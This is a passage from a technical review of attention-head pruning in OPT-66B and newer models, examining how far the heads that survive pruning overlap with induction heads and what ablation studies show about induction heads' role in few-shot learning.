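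Later methods do update their choices as they remove heads. In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) remove a small batch of heads, measure the model's predictions again without each remaining candidate, and then choose the next batch. They still found that removing one head at a time took too much computation.

The most serious problem is that scoring each head separately ignores how heads work together. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Causal Head Gating*, using four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each head a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on) and trained only the gates, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to shut. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open under pressure to shut, interferes if its gate stays shut under pressure to open, and is irrelevant if its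 gate follows the pressure both times.

Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times for each model and task, from different random starting points. Across the tasks, 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run, but very few did so in every run. For grammar tasks, about 1% of heads helped every time. For common-sense questions, the figure was 3 to 5% in three of the models and 19% in the fourth. They conclude that a model contains several largely separate sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. If the same is true of OPT-66B, its surviving heads are one such set, and another might have worked just as well.

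For mathematics, by contrast, between 18 and 38% of heads helped in every run, and only 39% were irrelevant, compared with 63 to 65% for grammar and common sense. More demanding tasks seem to allow less freedom in the choice of heads and leave fewer that can be pruned.

### Other criteria pick different heads

If several sets of heads are sufficient, different pruning criteria should arrive at different ones. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* compares three criteria. One removes the heads that pay the most attention to the marker at the start of the text (the "sink"). Another removes the heads with the smallest weights. The third, called Wanda, multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the inputs they receive. The overlap between two sets of removed heads is their intersection-over-union, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With a quarter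 of the heads pruned, the overlaps were:

| Model | Sink and Wanda | Sink and weight size | Wanda and weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.14, so the sets selected by the sink and weight-size criteria overlap no more than chance would predict.

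Some of this disagreement arises because some criteria are worse than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a quarter of the heads by weight size lowered average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests from 67% to 40%, while removing a quarter by the sink criterion lowered it only to 63%. But good criteria can also choose different heads. When an eighth of that model's heads were removed, accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points under the sink criterion and by 2.6 under Wanda, although only about 55% of the removed heads were the same.

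None of those criteria uses gradients, but *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) tested one that does. It is closely related to the importance score, but multiplies gradients by a head's weights instead of its output. The paper compared criteria by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text, for which lower is better. The gradient criterion did best in 8 of 15 combinations of model and pruning level. With an eighth of the heads removed from Llama-3-8B, it gave a perplexity of 11.1, compared with 20.4 for a criterion that keeps heads with unusually large weights. For OPT-6.7B, a smaller model in the same family as OPT-66B, the gradient criterion did worse, with 28.5 compared with 18.5 for large weights. Gradients are a reasonable basis for pruning, but they may not be the best one for the OPT family.

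Which heads survive pruning depends on the text used to judge them as well as on the formula. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reports an experiment that trained on/off gates to remove as many heads as possible without raising the loss, once on Wikipedia articles and once on LAMBADA. GPT-2-XL kept 471 of its 1,200 heads for Wikipedia and 642 for LAMBADA, and the two sets differed. Their overlap isn't reported, so the smaller set might lie mostly inside the larger one. The choice of heads mattered greatly on Wikipedia, where the chosen 471 gave a perplexity of 9.2, slightly better than the full model's 10.1, while 471 random heads gave 147.

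The surviving heads of OPT-66B are therefore those that one criterion selected on one set of tasks. Any overlap found between them and induction heads may not hold for heads selected in another way.

### Evidence from newer models

Bansal and colleagues chose OPT-66B, a 2022 model, because it was then the largest dense model of its kind that the public could download. They suggest that large models may be undertrained. If so, a model that has learned more from its data might have fewer heads it could do without.

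Studies of newer models find less room for pruning, though none is directly comparable. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 ways of spotting inactive heads in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, they could zero about 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They chose the heads separately for each input, which should have made pruning easier. But they never zeroed more than about 30% of the heads, and they looked for heads with little activity instead of estimating the effect on the loss.

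The effect of pruning depends heavily on the task. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, removed a quarter of the heads from Llama-3.1-8B using four existing criteria. Accuracy fell from 71% to between 45 and 57% on the factual questions of TriviaQA, and from 50% to less than 3% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. A model has to write out several correct steps to solve a GSM8K problem, while most of the 14 tasks for OPT-66B only require it to choose between given options. If Bansal and colleagues had included a task like GSM8K, they might have seen accuracy drop after removing far fewer heads.

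Perplexity can also show damage that accuracy does not. In OPT-6.7B, the best criterion that Dewage and colleagues tried gave a perplexity of 28 with a quarter of the heads removed and 152 with half removed. OPT-6.7B is a tenth the size of OPT-66B and may have less redundancy, but a pruned model may predict text poorly even if its accuracy has not dropped.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the OPT-66B experiment on a newer model of similar size. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues come closest with Qwen3-32B, but they prune its feed-forward networks at the same time, so their results do not isolate the effect of pruning heads. They also remove whole groups of heads that share keys and values instead of single heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* reports results for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but only for removing whole layers, and lists models of 70 billion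 parameters and above as future work.

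## How far the surviving heads and the induction heads overlap

Bansal and colleagues scored every head in OPT-66B for importance, prefix matching and copying. They then removed heads in order of importance and tracked how much of the model's total prefix matching and copying remained. This meant they didn't have to choose a cutoff for what counts as an induction head, but the result is harder to interpret than a count of the induction heads that survive pruning.

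### Retained capacity

Let $s_h$ be the prefix-matching score of head $h$, and let $S(p)$ be the set of heads left after pruning the least important share $p$. The model's total capacity for prefix matching is the sum of $s_h$ over all 4,608 heads. Retained capacity is the share of this sum that the surviving heads hold:

$$R(p) = \frac{\sum_{h \in S(p)} s_h}{\sum_{h} s_h}.$$

Retained copying capacity is calculated the same way, using copying scores instead of prefix-matching scores. Both curves must start at 100% and end at zero, so only their shape between those points is informative.

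If importance were unrelated to prefix matching, removing 70% of the heads would leave about 30% of the prefix-matching capacity, and the curve would be the straight line $R(p) = 1 - p$. A curve above this line means the surviving heads match prefixes better than the average head.

The steepness of the curve also has a simple meaning. When a further share $\delta$ of the heads goes, the loss of capacity is

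$$R(p) - R(p+\delta) = \delta \cdot \frac{\text{mean score of the heads just removed}}{\text{mean score of all heads}}.$$

When a pruning step removes 10% of all heads, a 5-percentage-point drop in retained capacity means the removed heads had half the average score, and a 20-point drop means they had twice the average.

### The curves for OPT-66B

Removing the least important 20% of heads leaves most of the prefix-matching capacity, which falls steeply only after 40% are removed. The 1,800 or so least important heads are therefore mostly poor at prefix matching, which is why this curve lies above the chance line.

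Bansal and colleagues plot the curves but give no percentages in their text, not even for the 70% mark, where accuracy begins to suffer. The shape of the curve still sets some limits. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the capacity remained at the 40% mark and that the curve never became less steep. At the 70% mark, the surviving heads would then hold between 40% of the capacity (if the curve ran straight from the 40% mark to zero) and 65% (if it kept falling by 5 points for every 10% of heads removed). Both figures are above the 30% expected by chance, but much of the capacity would still be in heads that the model can apparently do without.

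Copying capacity, by contrast, falls quickly from the first pruning step. Doan and colleagues describe the decline as almost linear, which is what removing heads at random would produce. A head's importance for the 14 tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well it copies.

Doan and colleagues conclude instead that nearly all heads can copy. They mistakenly say the heads were pruned in order of copying score, but the heads were pruned in order of importance. If the worst copiers had been pruned first, a straight line would mean that all heads copy about equally well. With an importance ranking, the line could be straight even if only one head in 50 copied, as long as those heads were spread evenly through the ranking. The relatively large number of heads with high copying scores is better evidence that copying is widespread.

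The case for an overlap therefore rests on prefix matching alone. An induction head must also copy, and Bansal and colleagues show no curve for a combined measure, such as the product of the prefix-matching and copying scores. The important prefix-matching heads could copy the token they find, or they could use it in some other way.

### Why capacity falls before accuracy

Prefix-matching capacity starts to fall steeply once 40% of heads are pruned, but average accuracy hardly changes until about 70%. If the curve is as steep as described, the 1,382 heads pruned between these two points have above-average prefix-matching scores.

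Part of this gap comes from comparing two different rankings. The 70% figure is based on pruning with each task's own ranking, while the capacity curves use the aggregate ranking. Bansal and colleagues also measured accuracy under the aggregate ranking, in an experiment that removed attention heads and feed-forward networks together. With all the feed-forward networks left in place, average accuracy over the 14 tasks was:

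| Heads pruned | Zero-shot | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| 40% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| 50% | 57% | 57% | 58% |
| 60% | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| 70% | 53% | 50% | 53% |

Under this ranking, accuracy starts to fall when 60% of heads are removed and is 4 to 7 points lower at 70%. With half the feed-forward networks removed, accuracy was between 35 and 40% however many heads remained, which is probably close to guessing, since many of the tasks offer only two options. The full model scores about 20 points above that, so removing 70% of the heads loses between a fifth and a third of its advantage over guessing.

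The gap is therefore closer to 20 points of pruning than 30, but it still needs an explanation. The capacity lost after the 40% mark may belong to hundreds of heads with weak scores, which add to the sum without performing useful induction. The model may also have more induction heads than it needs, so that the remaining ones can make up for those removed. Or the tasks may make little use of induction. The curves don't show which explanation is right, because they add strong and weak heads together. A separate curve for the hundred or so best prefix-matching heads would help. If nearly all of them survived to the 70% mark, the first explanation would look right.

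### Examples in the prompt and differences between tasks

Heads that matter for few-shot prompts generally have higher prefix-matching scores than heads that matter for zero-shot prompts, as one would expect if induction helps a model use examples. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the idea with a prompt that gives "ich mag Hunde" as the German for "I like dogs" and then asks for the German for "I like ducks". The model can reuse "ich mag" from the first translation, which a zero-shot prompt would not include, and only has to find the word for ducks.

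However, a few-shot prompt also repeats its layout. The words "German phrase:" come before every answer, and a head could score as important because it helps the model follow this format. The difference between few-shot and zero-shot rankings is evidence that induction-like heads are useful when a prompt contains examples, but not that they infer the task.

The curves also differ between tasks. When heads are pruned by HellaSwag's or ReCoRD's own ranking, prefix-matching capacity falls more slowly at first than with OpenBookQA's ranking, so the heads least important to HellaSwag and ReCoRD are worse at prefix matching than those least important to OpenBookQA. Bansal and colleagues conclude that some tasks rely on induction heads more than others. This seems plausible for ReCoRD, because its answers are names that occur in the passage, and a model can find them by attending to earlier text.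 ReCoRD and OpenBookQA also have the least similar rankings of any two tasks in the zero-shot setting, with a correlation of 0.10.

The difference may also be due to accuracy, since OPT-66B does well on HellaSwag and ReCoRD but worse on OpenBookQA. On a task the model often fails, the importance score may identify useful heads less reliably. A noisier ranking moves the capacity curve towards the chance line regardless of the role of induction. Separating the two explanations would require comparing tasks on which the model is about equally accurate.

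### Which layers the heads are in

Bansal and colleagues also compared maps of the scores by eye. Heads with high prefix-matching scores are in layers 31 and above, and the vast majority of heads with high copying scores are in layers 41 and above. The important heads are mainly in the middle layers. The researchers see an overlap between these maps, but it is only partial.

The paper does not specify which layers count as the middle. If it means the middle third of the 64 layers, roughly layers 22 to 43, that range shares 13 layers with the prefix-matching region but only three with the copying region. Heads that do both prefix matching and copying would then be mostly above the layers where importance is highest. The important heads in layers 22 to 30 would also have to be important for some reason other than strong prefix matching.

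Induction heads may appear unusually late in OPT-66B. They begin just before its halfway point, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found them generally in the early-middle layers of the 12 models they studied. The position of induction heads relative to the important heads could therefore differ in other models.

Even where important heads and induction heads occur in the same regions of a model, they may not be the same heads, since a single layer could contain several of each with none in common.

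Location alone could also raise the retained-capacity curve above the chance line. Suppose half the heads in layers 20 to 45 survive pruning and 16% of those in other layers do, for a total of 1,382 survivors. If all the strong prefix-matching heads were in layers 31 to 45, about half of them would survive instead of 30%, even if importance and prefix matching were unrelated within each layer. A simple control would be to shuffle the prefix-matching scores among the heads of each layer and recompute the curve. If the real curve were no higher than the shuffled one, depth alone could explain the overlap. Bansal and colleagues do not report such a control.

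### Two directions of overlap

An overlap between the surviving heads and the induction heads can mean that most induction heads survive or that most surviving heads are induction heads. One can be true without the other because the two sets have very different sizes.

Suppose that the top 2% of OPT-66B's heads by prefix-matching score, or 92 heads, count as induction heads, and that 30% of all heads, or 1,382, survive. If survival were random, about 28 of the 92 would be among the survivors ($92 \times 0.3 = 27.6$), and 95% of the time the number would be between 19 and 36. A count of 60 would therefore be strong evidence that induction heads are more likely to survive than other heads. But those 60 would still be a small minority of the survivors:

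| Induction heads that survive | Share of all induction heads | Share of all survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 28 (chance) | 30% | 2.0% |
| 60 | 65% | 4.3% |
| 92 (all of them) | 100% | 6.7% |

Even if every induction head survived, 1,290 of the 1,382 surviving heads would not be induction heads. The proportion depends on the cutoff for counting a head as an induction head. But even if a generous cutoff included the top 10% of heads and all of them survived, they would make up only a third of the survivors.

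Bansal and colleagues' claims are consistent with this arithmetic. They write that induction heads overlap with important heads "to varying degrees" and are not the only heads capable of sophisticated in-context learning. Their summary for a general audience, Amazon Science's *Do large language models really need all those layers*, repeats both qualifications. Crosbie and Shutova also describe the finding cautiously, as "some degree of overlap". None of this supports the claim that the surviving heads are mainly induction heads, and the sizes of the sets nearly rule it out.

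Some of the other survivors may be related heads that the standard test misses, such as concept induction heads, which copy whole words. Feucht and colleagues found that attention to a word's last token correlates with whole-word copying about as well as attention to the next token correlates with ordinary copying, although both correlations are noisy. Their test came more than two years after the OPT-66B study, so it is unknown how many of the 1,290 would pass it. Other survivors could be function-vector heads, which carry information about the task.

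Retained capacity cannot be converted into a count of surviving induction heads either. Imagine that the 92 induction heads have an average prefix-matching score of 0.5 and the other 4,516 heads an average of 0.02. The induction heads then add up to 46 and the rest to about 90, so the heads that barely match prefixes hold two thirds of the total "capacity". A retained capacity of 53% at the 70% mark could arise in at least two ways:

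- All 92 induction heads survive, together with 1,290 ordinary heads of average score.
- Only 40 induction heads survive, together with 1,342 ordinary heads whose average score is just under 0.04.

In the first case, pruning keeps every induction head. In the second, it removes more than half of them, and the curve stays well above the chance line largely because of small differences among non-induction heads. These numbers are invented, but the real scores have a similar distribution, with a few high scores among thousands of others.

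### What the OPT-66B study does not report

Bansal and colleagues could have largely settled how far the two sets of heads overlap with data they already had. They do not report how many heads count as induction heads, how many of those survive pruning, or how many heads score highly for both prefix matching and copying. They also do not give a rank correlation between importance and prefix matching. They published their code, so anyone with the hardware to run OPT-66B could calculate these figures.

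Both a count of shared heads and a correlation would be useful, because one can be high when the other is low. When Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, they found few or no heads in the top 2% for both, even though the two scores were correlated across heads. The correlation covers the whole ranking, including the many heads that score low on both, while the count covers only the top heads and depends on the cutoff.

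The study does not show that induction is why any of these heads matter. Bansal and colleagues infer from the overlap that induction heads can do more than match and copy literally, for example by matching concepts. But a head that is good at literal induction might instead be important because the prompts contain literal repetition, such as a name that appears in both the passage and the answer. The researchers say they do not claim a causal link between a head's ability to perform induction and its role in more sophisticated in-context learning.

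### Overlap in other models

A more recent study does count the shared heads, though in much smaller models. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, which means they trained each model further on a particular task. The tasks were judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French, with two datasets for each.

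Li and colleagues identified the important heads with edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between a model's components. They hid the key words in each input, such as the answer within a passage, and recorded how the signals along each connection changed. Multiplying this change by a gradient estimates how much the connection matters, much as the importance score does for a head in OPT-66B. They counted heads attached to the 400 highest-scoring connections as important. To check the estimate, they replaced the signals on those connections with those from the altered inputs. Performance fell by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections.

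They identified induction heads with a two-copy prefix-matching test and compared the sets by intersection-over-union. The results ranged from 0 to 16.7%. Since two sets can share many heads by luck, these percentages mean little without a chance level, which the paper doesn't give. It can be worked out from the sizes of the sets and the number of heads in each model. These are some of the results:

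| Model and dataset | Induction heads | Important heads | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, CoQA (questions) | 24 | 109 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-2 Small, SST-2 (sentiment) | 24 | 80 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, KDE4 (translation) | 33 | 116 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoQA (questions) | 62 | 162 | 13 | 20 |
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA (questions) | 61 | 227 | 12 | 14 |
| Llama-2-7B, SST-2 (sentiment) | 52 | 94 | 0 | 5 |

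The highest overlap in the study, 16.7% for GPT-2 Small on CoQA, is almost exactly the overlap expected by chance. In 22 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the two sets share fewer heads than expected by chance, sometimes far fewer. The only clear exception is Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, another set of questions about passages. That result may contain an error, because it lists 15 induction heads, while the other five results for the same model list between 49 and 61.

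The OPT-66B study tested few-shot learning, while Li and colleagues tested fine-tuned models, which may explain why their findings look like opposites. A fine-tuned model has learned its task through changes to its weights, so it doesn't need to learn the task from examples in the prompt. Depth may also contribute. Li and colleagues found that the important components are concentrated in a few layers, and if most induction heads are in other layers, the overlap will be below chance regardless of what the individual heads do. Their results show that important heads need not be induction heads, even in models with many of both, but do not refute an overlap in few-shot learning.

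In three of the four models, the overlap was highest for questions whose answer the model has to find in a passage. This is one point of agreement with the OPT-66B results, where ReCoRD, a task of the same kind, seems to be among the tasks that depend most on prefix matching.

No published study appears to report a rank correlation between importance and induction scores for a model as large as OPT-66B. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) comes close to measuring one in a small transformer. Its experiment removed all but two heads in the second layer, keeping one the same and changing the other each time. The model's performance rose directly with the changing head's induction strength, defined as its attention to the correct token minus its average attention to the incorrect ones. A close relationship is expected in this case because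 induction strength and performance both concern the same in-context task. In OPT-66B, the importance and induction scores come from unrelated inputs, so a head could score well on only one of them.

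## What is lost when induction heads are removed

The overlap in OPT-66B does not show that the model needs its induction heads. Disabling those heads and measuring what the model can no longer do would test this more directly. Bansal and colleagues did not do this, but other researchers have done it on smaller models.

### The evidence from 2022

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They studied 34 models and graded their own evidence by type of model:

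| Claim | Small models without feed-forward networks | Small models with them | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes from removing individual heads in models with at most six layers. In the models without feed-forward networks, induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference. Results for models with feed-forward networks are harder to interpret, because some of the difference may come from interactions between heads and feed-forward networks.

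Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. Their main evidence for these models is timing. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads appeared in the same period. But the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, which makes the shared timing weaker evidence. They also suggest another explanation, that models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads would be one of several mechanisms that appear as a result.

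All of this evidence depends on the token-loss difference, which copying improves. Olsson and colleagues found that during this period, models reading the opening of *Harry Potter* got better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name came up again. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The ablations therefore show that small models need induction heads to exploit repetition, but they did not measure few-shot accuracy.

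### Removing the best prefix matchers

Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B after removing the 1% and then the 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. That is about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 and 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B.

The induction heads were removed by mean ablation, which replaced each head's output with its average over passages of ordinary English unrelated to the test tasks. The control removed randomly chosen heads instead, with the same number from each layer.

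Their first tasks have patterns that a model is unlikely to know from training. In Repetition, the model labels a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it alternates, as in P L P L, and "Bar" if it is random. In Centre-embedding, "Foo" means a five-letter sequence that mirrors itself, as in G L O L G. Other tasks use pairs of words, with one label for a fruit and an animal and another for a piece of furniture and a profession. The prompt contained ten solved examples, or 20 for the version with four labels. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

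| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
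| InternLM2-20B, Centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy with two labels and 25% with four. On Repetition, removing ten induction heads eliminated about three quarters of Llama-3-8B's advantage over guessing, and removing 31 eliminated nearly all of it. Removing random heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect.

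InternLM2-20B also lost more from removing induction heads than from removing random ones, but it was more robust. It kept about 60% of its advantage on Repetition, and removing three times as many heads hardly lowered its score further. Something other than its 69 best prefix-matching heads must support the remaining advantage. The greater robustness could be an effect of size, but the two models also differ in training data and architecture, so one comparison cannot settle it. InternLM2-20B is the largest model in these targeted ablations, but is less than a third the size of OPT-66B.

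Crosbie and Shutova also ran the experiment with zero ablation, drawing the random heads from any layer except the last. Removing 3% of heads at random then lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on Repetition by only 0.1 points, compared with 11.6 points in the main experiment. The ablation method changed too, so the difference may not be due only to which heads were drawn. But it suggests that the layers containing induction heads are important in general, and that a control which ignores depth would exaggerate the role of induction. Removing the induction heads had almost the same effect under zero ablation as in the main experiment, with accuracy falling to 59.5% when the top 1% were removed.

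### Language tasks

Crosbie and Shutova next turned to ordinary classification tasks. A model can often do these without examples, so they looked at how much the examples help, subtracting zero-shot accuracy from accuracy with ten examples. The table gives this benefit in percentage points for some of the tasks, calculated from their accuracy figures:

| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction removed | 1% random removed |
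|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SUBJ (is the text subjective?) | 22.1 | 8.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, WIC (does a word keep its meaning?) | 10.2 | 5.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, ETHOS (is it hate speech?) | 10.2 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 8.3 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 (is the review positive?) | 2.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, SUBJ | 20.3 | 11.9 | 20.9 |
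| InternLM2-20B, RTE | 6.0 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

On most tasks, removing induction heads reduced the benefit of the examples more than removing random heads did. ETHOS is an exception in Llama-3-8B. Crosbie and Shutova report the changes as percentages, which makes some look large. For example, the benefit on SST-2 fell by 113%, but the examples had raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. The results for SUBJ are more convincing because the benefit was large in both models.

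Removing induction heads reduced accuracy much more when the usual labels were replaced with the meaningless "Foo" and "Bar". On SST-2, removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 94.6% to 92.5% with the labels "Positive" and "Negative", but from 94.0% to 70.7% with "Foo" and "Bar". The reviews were of the same kind in both cases, so the model could presumably still recognise a positive review. But it had partly lost the ability to learn from the prompt which label stood for "positive".

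In InternLM2-20B, the importance of induction heads varied by task. With meaningless labels, removing induction heads equal to 3% of all its heads lowered accuracy on SST-2 only from 94.1% to 92.3%. On RTE, also with meaningless labels, removing just 1% lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 61.7%, while removing as many random heads lowered it to 77.7%.

### Blocking only the induction pattern

Removing a head also removes anything it does besides induction. Crosbie and Shutova therefore ran an attention-knockout experiment, which leaves a head in place but prevents it from attending to certain tokens. They set the attention scores for these tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so each token got a weight of zero and the head redistributed its attention over the rest. They blocked tokens that directly followed an earlier token of the same category as the current one. In the word tasks, a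 fruit could not attend to the animals that came directly after earlier fruits. Each example ends with a colon and a label, so the final colon could not attend to the earlier labels.

On the Repetition task with ten examples, blocking the induction attention pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 91.3% to 65.3%. Removing the heads altogether gave a similar accuracy of 59.7%. Most of these heads' contribution to the task therefore seems to depend on attending to the tokens that induction would select.

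In InternLM2-20B, blocking the induction pattern in the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy on Repetition to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the heads were removed by mean ablation. One likely reason is that a blocked head still has to attend to something, so it may add misleading information to the residual stream, whereas mean ablation adds only a constant. If so, the blocking result overstates how much the model needs the pattern.

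The experiment also did not block the same tokens in random heads, which would have been a useful control. Losing access to the labels in the examples would impair any head that reads them, whether or not it finds them by induction. Crosbie and Shutova ran the knockout only on the artificial tasks, so it is unclear how far the result extends to ordinary language.

### Later ablations in models of similar size

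Doan and colleagues repeated the artificial tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, but reported results separately for sequences with and without a pattern. Zeroing the top 3% of heads reduced accuracy on patterned sequences by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task, but raised accuracy on random sequences by 3 to 38 points. The model seems to have shifted towards answering "Bar", the label for random sequences. Because the two kinds of sequence were equally common, overall accuracy fell by only 19 to 31 points.

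In their text, Doan and colleagues attribute a collapse of this size to the removal of just three heads. They probably meant 3%, or 31 heads, because the figures nearly match those for 3% in their table, and their conclusion describes the effect of removing 1% (ten heads) as modest. Their scoring may also have made the effect look larger than in Crosbie and Shutova's experiment. Crosbie and Shutova compared the probabilities of the permitted labels, while Doan and colleagues took whatever token the model produced next. They found that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes produced broken output after losing induction heads, which would count as a wrong answer even if the right label was still the most probable of the permitted ones.

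Doan and colleagues also tested "repetition neurons", units in the feed-forward networks that become more active when a model starts repeating itself. Zeroing 250 of these neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced correct answers on patterned sequences by 38 to 68 points. Zeroing them together with the induction heads reduced correct answers by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate these neurons. The heads and neurons could also produce the same result by contributing separately, but in either case the model relies on both.

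Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested the basic behaviour of induction without any task. They gave a model 500 common words in random order and then repeated one word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability that the model gave to the word that had followed it, averaged over 5,000 random orders. They removed up to 300 heads from four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the versions trained to follow instructions, the probabilities were:

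| Model | 1 induction head removed | 10 removed | 100 removed | 300 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42% | 0.14% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.35% | 0.26% | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The probability fell substantially in every model except Llama, which had shown little tendency to continue the list beforehand. Removing random heads usually raised it. Removing induction heads from only the upper or lower half of the layers had less effect than removing the same number from the whole model, which suggests that the relevant heads are spread over many layers.

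The probabilities are small because one repeated word is a weak hint that the whole list is about to repeat. A second experiment made the task explicit. The prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to complete the copy of the last list. This is few-shot learning, but the task consists entirely of copying. Both Llama and Qwen learned it, and removing induction heads harmed their recall more than removing random heads did.

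It is also somewhat unclear which heads Bajaj and colleagues removed. They report a mean induction score of 0.34 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and describe most heads as having similar scores. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads reached 0.3. Both scores are supposed to measure average attention to the same kind of token, so the difference is hard to explain unless the calculations differ. The contrast with random heads shows that Bajaj and colleagues' ranking captured something relevant, but it may not have identified the same induction heads as Crosbie and Shutova's.

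All these ablations remove heads chosen by how well they match prefixes. The results therefore cannot rule out that some of these heads matter for a second function, such as carrying information about the task. This is why later experiments were designed to separate induction heads from function-vector heads.

### Training with extra copying

An ablation shows what a finished model relies on, but not what it could have learned to rely on instead. To study that, researchers have to change the training. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to give models more practice at induction. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters in four ways:

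- on natural text only;
- with added snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens;
- with snippets in which the second half was reversed;
- with a random mixture of the two kinds.

At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All four used the same amount of computation.

At the two smaller sizes, models trained with snippets developed induction heads in earlier layers. This made almost no difference to few-shot accuracy on 14 standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the best model with snippets averaged 24.3%, compared with 24.2% for the model trained on natural text. At that size, the natural-text model was clearly better on 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list. The snippets had replaced some natural text, which may account for part of the difference.

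Sabry and Belz then removed the highest-scoring induction heads and, separately, the same number of random heads. These are the relative changes in the average score on the 19 tasks:

| Parameters | Natural text: induction | Natural text: random | Forward copying: induction | Forward copying: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
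| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads hurt the natural-text models most, although the other models had been explicitly trained to copy. Sabry and Belz conclude that a model can contain induction heads without depending on them, perhaps because the extra training creates redundant copies of these heads.

The ablation is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper describes the removed heads as the top 2% in each layer, with a minimum of one. No layer had more than 24 heads, so the ablation always removed one per layer, or between 4 and 8% of all heads. In the natural-text models, only 3 of the 12 selected heads had a positive induction score at the smallest size, 7 of 30 at the next and 12 of 30 at the largest. Most of the removed "induction heads" therefore had the highest score in their layer without having a positive one. Removing random heads also improved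 performance by 17% in one case, which shows how noisy the results are. The finding that more induction did not improve few-shot learning is more secure because it does not depend on the ablation.

### Training with less copying

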